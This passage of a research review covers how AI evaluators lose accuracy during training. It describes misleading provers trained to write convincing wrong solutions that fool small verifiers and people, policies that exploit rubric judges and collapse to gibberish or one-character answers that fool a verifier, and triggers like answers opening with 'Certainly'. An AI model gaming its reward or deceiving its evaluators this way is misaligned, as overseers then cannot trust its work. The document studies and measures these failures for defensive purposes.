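| Misleading role, score above average | $-V'$ | $+V'$ |
| Either role, score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if its answer is correct and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. An unconvincing solution loses 1 in either case, which encourages the prover to be convincing in both roles.

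An alternative reward gave a fixed penalty when the answer did not suit the role, and otherwise gave the verifier's score. Under this reward, the helpful and misleading solutions developed different styles, which even a very small classifier could tell apart. A verifier trained on them can succeed by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the main reward, the same kind of classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

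In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any similar prover could write (soundness). In this report's terms, soundness means a false positive rate of zero, even on outputs designed to fool the evaluator. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game reaches a stable outcome of this kind if the prover can produce any solution and always responds optimally to the verifier. Real models meet neither condition, so the researchers tested how long it took to fool each verifier.

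They trained new misleading provers against verifiers from successive rounds, and the provers needed increasingly more steps to succeed. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no misleading prover succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. The method worked poorly with a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, and training produced repetitive nonsense. It also failed with a verifier as large as the prover, which did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

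### Human accuracy on helpful and misleading solutions

The main study included the helpful prover's solutions from the end of each round. People judged them more accurately and faster in later rounds. By the last round, people were about as accurate as they were on solutions from the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

The prover restarts from the same weights each round, so the rounds are not successive checkpoints of one policy. The rise in human accuracy shows that a better-trained verifier led to more readable solutions, but not how human accuracy changed within a round.

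People judged the misleading prover's solutions fairly accurately at first, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the misleading solution correctly makes Shawna 9 but then calculates 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the later version is all correct, so a reader has to compare it with the problem to find the mistake.

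Kirchner and colleagues call this test potentially flawed. It was an early pilot with only 10 evaluators, who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the fall in accuracy, while practice would have made the true fall look smaller. GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the solutions offer some independent support for the result. In later rounds, the worst passage in each solution still scored very low but the average score rose, so the errors had become confined to fewer passages.

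Wrong solutions that were better at fooling a small verifier also seemed to fool people more often, although people did not judge any of the misleading prover's solutions. The helpful solutions are stronger evidence that the small model was a useful stand-in for a person, because they come from the larger, randomised test.

The same pilot tested a simpler method that is closer to ordinary RLHF. The policy had no assigned role and was trained only to raise the verifier's score, and its outputs became training data for the next verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but people's accuracy in judging the policy's solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot could easily have missed a real change because it had so few evaluators and the rounds were in a fixed order.

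### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that checkability training achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. These figures imply that the starting model solved roughly 40% of the problems.

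The experiment may exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be readable. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so it had no room for rough work that would confuse a reader. The helpful and misleading roles also shared one set of weights, so learning to write wrong solutions may have made the model worse at writing correct ones. Consistent with this, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Stopping the correctness-only run earlier would also have given a more readable but less accurate model, although the researchers know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

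In the puzzle experiments, Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that let GPT-4o-mini work out the answer without seeing the question. The reasoning became more self-contained, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the correctness reward alone. The gain in self-containment remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question, an obvious way to exploit the reward. They did not test whether people found the new reasoning easier to judge.

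### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to turn the first model's work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a Llama-2-7B solver only for correctness and then froze it. A translator, also based on Llama-2-7B, reads the problem and the solver's work and writes a new solution. The verifier is a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B.

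The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, and a more convincing solution earns more reward if that answer is correct and less if it is wrong. In the misleading role, the translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Training then alternates between translator and verifier, as in the original game.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, as one would expect from a model that learns to copy another model's answer. An ordinary prover trained with the original method was right only 22.3% of the time, but Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of the gap.

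They ran no tests with people and judged readability from sample outputs, which became shorter and more structured over the rounds. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. In the last round, the faithful translator lists the 42 books, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The misleading translator writes essentially the same two steps but gives the answer as 126, so the faithful version leaves out the step that distinguishes it from the wrong one.

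A human test would need to include the solver's mistakes, which make up 43% of its answers. The translator usually keeps a wrong answer and rewrites the argument for it. The rewrite could make the error easier to spot by setting out the steps clearly, or harder to spot by presenting them neatly. If different people judged the original and translated versions of the same wrong solutions, the results would show whether translation lowers or raises the false positive rate.

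## Tracking a model judge during reinforcement learning

OpenAI's human tests used 75 evaluators and covered only three checkpoints of the ordinary training run. A model judge is much cheaper to test, because researchers can run it on new outputs every few dozen steps and use stronger models to supply the reference labels. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests for four training runs at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

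### A training judge and a reference panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to answer open-ended medical and science questions, which have no answer key. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A medical rubric had about 26 criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease. The training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. An answer that met criteria worth 12 of 30 points earned a reward of 0.4.

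In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. The reference panel, which never supplied reward, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong judge agreed on 92% of items in both subjects.

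The tracking procedure had four steps:

1. Before training, the researchers set aside 300 test prompts per subject.
2. Every 25 training steps, the current policy answered all 300.
3. The training judge and the three panel models marked every rubric item, using the same instructions.
4. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the panel's and with its own verdicts from 25 steps earlier.

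With 19 checkpoints after the start, this takes about 17,000 panel gradings per run, since one call covers a whole rubric.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know where the policy's latest gains in reward came from, so they looked only at items that the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. For item $k$ of prompt $i$, let $w_{i,k}$ be its weight. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the judge credits the item now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $U_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it now. Both are otherwise 0. Then

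$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, U_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

The table shows an invented rubric for a question about a child's fever.

| Rubric item | Weight | Judge at step 75 | Judge at step 100 | Panel models that accept at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines a fever by temperature | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Gives the dose by weight and the daily maximum | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
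| Lists three warning signs | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Explains why children should not take aspirin | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Says when to call a doctor | 5 | Not met | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends fluids and explains why | 1 | Met | Met | 0 |

The three newly credited items have a total weight of 9. The item about the dose, which has a weight of 4, is the only one that the whole panel rejects, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%.

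Two of the three panel models also reject the aspirin item. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 6/9, or 67%. Requiring unanimity gives a lower bound on the majority rate. It also gives some protection against shared weaknesses. GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI, and if GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as the training judge, the item is not counted.

The bound does not hold relative to human experts, because all three models may wrongly reject an item that the judge was right to credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with experts on about 3,200 items per subject, using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and fails. The panel's unanimous verdict and the strong training judge each scored about 80 out of 100, and the weak judge scored about 75. Experts might therefore side with either the strong judge or the panel when the two disagree.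 The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades a policy late in training.

### How it differs from a false positive rate

The false positive rate (FPR) for the same rubric covers the three items that the panel unanimously rejects, which have a total weight of 10. The judge credits two of them, the dose and the fluids, which have a combined weight of 5, so the weighted FPR is 50%. Unlike the exploitation rate, the FPR includes the judge's old mistake about fluids and its correct rejection of the item about calling a doctor.

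The two measures can differ widely. When the weak judge graded the untrained policy, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical items and 19.8% of all science items. The panel considered roughly 70 to 75% of items unmet at that stage, which implies an FPR of about 14% in medicine and 28% in science. At the first checkpoint after training began, the exploitation rate was already 39% in medicine and 63% in science.

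One reason for the gap is that new credits tend to come from borderline items. Suppose the policy stopped learning but kept writing fresh answers, and the judge credited each of 100 borderline items at random half the time. About 25 of them would be newly credited at each checkpoint. If the panel rejected 40% of those, the exploitation rate would be 40% at every checkpoint, even with no training. The change in the rate over time is therefore more informative than its level. Comparing two sets of answers from the same checkpoint would give the rate for an unchanged policy.

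The rate can also rise because real improvement slows down. If the judge newly credits 60 items correctly and 40 wrongly early in training, the rate is 40%. If it later credits 20 correctly and 40 wrongly, the rate is 67%, although the number of wrong credits is the same. A rising exploitation rate means that a larger share of the new reward comes from the judge's mistakes, but determining whether the judge's FPR has risen requires other evidence.

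### Results with a weak and a strong judge

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose and then levelled off. The training reward kept climbing until the end or close to it, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts stopped rising around the middle of training. This suggests the judge's FPR rose too. If the policy meets no more items than before but the judge credits more items, the judge must be accepting more unmet items or rejecting fewer met ones. Wrong rejections were only 6.8% of medical items at the start, so reducing them could have raised the training reward by only a limited amount.

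HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided an outside check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to 1,000 of these conversations.

| Step | Panel reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
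| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. A team that watched only the training reward would have kept the later, worse version. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested another warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which can be computed from the policy's own probabilities alone.

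Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak medical judge, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned more reward from the panel than the 7-billion version, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, but the rise appeared at all three sizes and the difference between the judges appeared in both subjects, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result.

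### The judges' recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them, such as the dose without the daily maximum.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion requires.
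- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer mentions a related idea or the general topic, and the judge treats this as the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policy earned more reward from mistakes that the judge had been making since the start. It did not suddenly discover a new trick, as the policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment did when it invented platform rules. GPT-5.4 was also a panel member, so its descriptions explain the panel's objections but don't independently confirm them.

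Such a breakdown can suggest fixes. For example, splitting the item about the dose and the daily maximum into two would make the judge less likely to give full credit for half an answer.

### A faulty rubric with an accurate judge

The exploitation rate assumes that the rubric describes a good answer. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the untrained policy with those from the end of the strong-judge medical run. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

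The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| After training | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The same three models reversed their preference when judging without the rubric, so the judge's mistakes in applying it can't be the main cause. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6% on things it should avoid, such as false statements. Training on these rubrics lengthened the policy's average answer from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and increased the number of false claims it contained.

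The size of the preference for the untrained policy depends partly on the instructions, which told the models to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Other instructions might have produced a smaller preference. But the lower ratings for factual correctness are hard to dismiss because the answers are medical.

This finding also limits what HealthBench can show. About 76% of the weight in its rubrics is for content that an answer should include, so it shares some of the training rubrics' bias towards long answers. On HealthBench questions where the panel's majority had a clear preference both with and without the rubric, the majority still favoured the untrained policy's answer 57% of the time when judging without it. The falling HealthBench score under the weak judge is good evidence of a problem, but the rising score under the strong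 judge doesn't show that the answers got better overall.

A team that tracks a rubric judge therefore needs to regrade the rubric items at each checkpoint to test the judge, and to compare whole answers without the rubric to test the rubric itself. A better judge helps only with grading errors, not with flaws in the rubric, although it did reduce the overall harm in the medical runs. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

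### Checkers for mathematical answers

Math problems with an answer key need no rubric, but the program that compares answers can still become less accurate. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested a widely used rule-based checker on solutions from models of different strengths. The checker recognised about 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models and a larger share from weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers often have forms that the rules don't cover.

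This suggests that such a checker would reject more correct answers as a policy improves, but the comparison is between separate models, not checkpoints of one policy. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the checker, its reward stayed close to the reference reward, so there was no sign of a large increase in wrong rejections.

The researchers also tried to recover the rejected answers with a hybrid verifier, which runs the rule-based checker first and passes only the answers it rejects to a small language model, which can still accept them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of this verifier. At every checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 prompts from the training data and had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers against the answer key. GPT-4o was a good reference for ordinary answers, agreeing almost perfectly with two people on a sample of 200.

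One version used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. Another used the same model after fine-tuning it to verify answers, which made it a better verifier by the usual test. Among answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones the model recognised from 49% to 62%. It also raised the share of the model's acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

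At about step 450, the training reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped, but the reward from GPT-4o did not rise with it. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its benchmark accuracy fell and the run collapsed. The fixed test had not revealed the verifier's weakness to such answers because it used real attempts at the problems.

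Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers on deliberately bad answers, but the results did not clearly explain why only the fine-tuned one failed. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of near-empty answers from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered that of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. The untuned verifier could therefore have been exploited too, and one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with another judge in which five of ten runs with the same setup collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to write nothing.

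A table of only the best scores would not have shown the failure. At its best checkpoint, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 58.1% on six benchmarks, almost the same as the 58.3% with the original verifier and well above the 55.1% with the rule-based checker alone.

### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no such growth in false positives when the evaluator was a set of unit tests. The study was preregistered, with the main analyses and decision rules fixed before the relevant data existed. It trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks. One group of runs earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The model, tasks and other training settings were the same in both groups.

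In the main runs, which used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the weaker original tests made progress look larger, giving 8.37 points more training reward after 400 steps. On new tasks, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, and the study ruled out a loss of more than 0.75 points from the weaker tests.

The researchers did new 800-step runs with one DeepSeek and one Llama model to look for slower growth. They tracked the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, and how often every rewarded program in a group failed it. Neither measure grew. For the second measure, they could reliably have detected a rise of about 3.4 points over the 800 steps in the DeepSeek runs, but would probably have missed a rise of four points in the Llama runs.

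An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set in the main runs found that 48% were truly wrong (interval 36% to 61%).

The FPR can rise even when the share of wrong programs among those rewarded stays flat, so the study gives good evidence that the reward did not become more corrupt, but weaker evidence that the tests kept catching the same proportion of mistakes.

### Which errors a policy can learn to trigger

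These results may differ because exploitation depends on whether the policy can learn a habit that triggers the evaluator's mistake. A curly bracket can fool a verifier on thousands of unrelated problems, so every success reinforces the same habit. A gap in the tests for one Python task helps only with that task. Even then, the wrong program has to come close enough to a solution to pass the existing tests, and a correct program earns the same reward.

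The programs in the leaky-tests study fit this explanation. The untrained models already wrote many of the same kinds of wrong program, and 16 samples per task, taken before training, predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 truly wrong programs examined were different, so the policy had not converged on one trick.

Rubrics are closer to the first case. A long answer that touches on many topics can earn credit on almost any medical question through loose matching. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak medical judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. This growth fits the explanation, although longer answers also properly met more criteria.

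Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test by Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. With an accurate checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and reached 64.3% when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy used it before training.

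An unreliable trigger may be safe on easy training problems yet worth exploiting on hard ones. If a trigger earns reward half the time for an answer that skips the work, the policy gets less reward from it than from doing the work on problems it solves 60% of the time, but five times as much on problems it solves only 10% of the time.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Wen and colleagues, whose policy did learn to write wrong programs that pass simple tests. Their reward used two tests per problem, their problems were harder, and their model had about 7 billion parameters, compared with 1 to 1.5 billion in the leaky-tests study. A larger model may learn a general style that suits simple tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as policies become more capable, and 800 steps of training small models can't rule that out. Training larger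 models on the same leaky tests would be a useful next experiment.

Retraining a judge on known triggers can help, but the judge then needs new tests. In the experiment where five of ten runs collapsed, retraining cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

### A policy that grades itself by majority vote

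Some training methods use the policy's own vote as the evaluator, without an answer key or a separate judge. The policy answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The evaluator therefore changes with every policy update.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) followed such a run in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and checked how often the reward from the vote matched the reward from an answer key. At first, the policy improved at least as fast as one trained with the answer key. Later, its reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. According to Gupta and Joshi, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

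Each update makes the most common answer more common. If each update doubles the odds of an answer that the policy gives 40% of the time at first, its share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. He et al. prove that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the policy ends up always giving that answer, even if it is wrong.

Reward accuracy can fall during this process even if the vote never picks a worse answer. Suppose a policy answers two problems eight times each:

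| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | 5 correct, 3 different wrong ones | 3 with the same wrong answer, 1 correct, 4 different wrong ones |
| Early rewards that match the key | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Late answers | 8 correct | 8 with the same wrong answer |
| Late rewards that match the key | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Throughout training, the vote is right on the easy problem and wrong on the hard one, but reward accuracy still falls from 75% to 50%. Early on, the vote correctly rejects scattered wrong answers. Later, the only wrong answers left are the ones it accepts, so the false positive rate rises from 30% to 100%.

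Measuring reward accuracy only before training would give a misleadingly good impression. In an earlier study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of rewards were correct because most wrong answers did not match the majority.

He and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for moving away from the original model. These changes delayed the decline, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, getting correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse when the researchers selected suitable problems, but not when they chose them at random.

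### What researchers should report

In their review of studies up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found few measurements of an evaluator's errors on the policy's own outputs during training, though they give no exact count. They consider it established that reward models and majority votes lose accuracy during training. They call the same claim about checkers that use an answer key a hypothesis, supported mainly by tests outside reinforcement learning.

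The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results each come from one training run or one combination of policy and judge.

Besides the evaluator's error rates at the start and end of training, the review asks authors to report several other things:

| What to report | What it can reveal |
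|---|---|
| The evaluator's exact version and settings | Two settings of the same checking software can disagree on half of equivalent answers |
| A trusted reward beside the training reward | The point where the two separate, as at step 450 with the fine-tuned verifier |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one | A collapse that the best score hides |
| Several runs and more than one family of models | Exploitation that appears only by chance or in one kind of model |
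| Results with random rewards, and on benchmarks newer than the model | Gains that don't come from the evaluator, such as the 21.4 points that one Qwen model gained from random rewards |
| Deliberate attempts to fool a model judge | Triggers that ordinary outputs don't contain |
| The individual verdicts and the code | Errors that an average conceals |

Publishing the individual verdicts would also make studies comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues track the share of new credits that are wrong, while Huang and colleagues track the gap between two rewards. The leaky-tests study tracks the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, and He and colleagues track the share of rewards that match the key. With each output's verdict and reference label at every checkpoint, other researchers could calculate false positive and false negative rates for all four studies.

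## Tracking a reward model across rounds of human preference data

A reward model trained on human preferences has no set of known correct answers to be checked against, so measuring its accuracy requires new human judgments. Companies that release successive chat models already collect these. For each release, people compare replies from recent models, and their choices become training data for the next reward model. Testing earlier reward models on the same choices takes only some computing time.

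### The accuracy matrix

The results form a matrix with a row for each version of the reward model and a column for each batch of preferences. Each cell gives the share of pairs in the batch for which that version scores the annotator's preferred reply higher, so random guessing would give 50%. The matrix has no false positive rates, because a reward model ranks two replies instead of accepting or rejecting one.

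The diagonal shows how each version performs on the newest batch in its training data. Cells to the right show how it performs on later batches, whose outputs were not in that data. The first of these cells matters most for training, because a policy trained with a reward model supplies replies for the next batch.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) includes such a matrix for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, either for the last reply in an existing conversation (static annotation) or after each turn of their own chat with the character (interactive annotation). The table gives accuracy in percent, first for static and then for interactive pairs, with later batches in bold.

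| Newest data in training (2024) | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | **57.2 / 50.3** | **55.8 / 50.0** | **57.5 / 51.3** |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | **55.7 / 51.0** | **55.5 / 52.1** |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | **61.9 / 54.6** |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

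On static pairs, the reward models scored 72 to 74% on their own newest batch and 56 to 62% on later ones. On interactive pairs, they scored 61 to 67% on their own newest batch and 50 to 55% on later ones. The September version ranked October's interactive pairs no better than chance.

The September version's static accuracy fell by 15 points on a batch dated 25 days later, then stayed between 56 and 58% for the next two batches. If the policy's gradual drift were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. More than the policy could also change between batches, since the conversations came partly from current user traffic, and the replies came from a pool of models and from prompting a model to rewrite a reply. The bold cells therefore measure the combined effect of these changes.

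Averages over all the data can hide this weakness. On all static pairs up to December, accuracy rose steadily from 65.2% for the September version to 74.6% for the December version. Much of this rise comes from the December version having trained on all the batches, including three that the September version had not trained on. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how the December version would do in January.

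One release, version 12, shows the risk of a policy relying too heavily on such a reward model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful releases. On internal prompts, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims to keep the reward model win rate below 65%, a limit based on eight public releases and one clear failure.

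### Earlier evidence of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of failure by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label the better reply in each of 90,000 training pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised outputs for a smaller model's score and scored the same outputs with the gold model. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell.

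They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with an experiment up to 60,000.

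Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study did not identify an explicit law for the amount of data. Policy size had little effect on when the gold score peaked.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores two points above average would then be, on average, one point above average in true quality. Optimisation would raise true quality by half as much as it raises the score, and further optimisation would never lower it. The gold score can fall only if the noise has a different form or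 the reward model overrates particular kinds of output that optimisation finds.

Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had seen the same problem with human preference data. Its researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy using one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. The researchers thought the reward models had seen too few high-scoring replies in training, so for about five weeks they collected comparisons on their latest policies and updated the models roughly weekly. In a test with equal amounts of data, people preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons.

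### Closer pairs are harder to rank

As the policy improves, the reward model's measured accuracy can also fall because the two replies in each pair become more alike and people find it harder to choose between them.

Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on test pairs from the original model, 70% on pairs from best-of-$n$ sampling, and 67% on pairs from policies after reinforcement learning. It had trained on other pairs from all three sources, so unfamiliar outputs don't explain the decline. The reinforcement learning policies supplied the fewest training pairs, which may account for some of it. But best-of-$n$ sampling supplied the most, and accuracy on its pairs was still lower than on the original model's.

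While Meta was developing Llama 2, which it released in 2023, annotators compared more than 1.4 million pairs of replies in 14 weekly batches and recorded how strongly they preferred the better reply. The share of pairs they called nearly equal rose sharply over the batches. Meta's reward model for helpfulness was much less accurate on such pairs, as the table shows. The shares of pairs in the table are invented to show the effect.

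| How much better the preferred reply was | Reward model's accuracy | Share of early pairs | Share of late pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Clearly | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly, or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 35% |
| All pairs | | 67.9% accuracy | 62.4% accuracy |

Overall accuracy falls by 5.5 points, although the reward model is exactly as good as before on each kind of pair.

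### Adjusting for annotator agreement

As with the experts' labels for research proposals, even an ideal reward model can't match every label when annotators disagree. It does best by picking the majority's favourite each time, so its highest possible accuracy on a batch is the average share of annotators who agree with the majority.

A team can estimate this limit by having two people judge each pair in a sample. If they agree on a share $A$ of the pairs, the best attainable accuracy lies in the range

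$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The upper end applies if all pairs are equally divisive, and the lower end if everyone agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest. Narrowing the range takes at least four labels per pair, because a third label adds no information about how disagreement varies between pairs.

The team can then ask how much of the attainable advantage over guessing the reward model achieves:

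$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 50\%}{\text{best accuracy} - 50\%}.$$

Suppose annotators agree on 74.5% of early pairs and 62.5% of late ones. If all pairs within a batch divide annotators equally, the best attainable accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 71% to 65% has a normalised accuracy of 60% both times, so closer pairs explain the whole decline. If the reward model's accuracy falls to 60% instead, its normalised accuracy drops to 40%, and closer pairs explain only part of the decline.

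The team can also test only on pairs with unanimous labels. In the same example, three annotators would all agree on 62% of the early pairs and 44% of the late ones. Their shared choice would match the majority view on 99.5% of those early pairs and 96.4% of those late ones, so the limit would hardly change. The team should report how many pairs it discarded, since the remaining pairs are easier than average when pairs differ in difficulty.

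A reward model's progress can also be clearer on unanimous labels than on single labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair matched 60.2% of such labels in the evaluation set, compared with 59.0% for a baseline without this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the two models scored 71.0% and 66.8%.

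Nie and colleagues do not report annotator agreement for each batch, so the accuracies in their matrix can't be normalised for it. Accuracies within a column can still be compared, because every reward model in a column judges the same pairs. On December's static pairs, the November version scored 61.9% and the December version 74.2%. Unless the December version had seen those exact pairs in training, its score shows that they were not too close for a reward model to rank.

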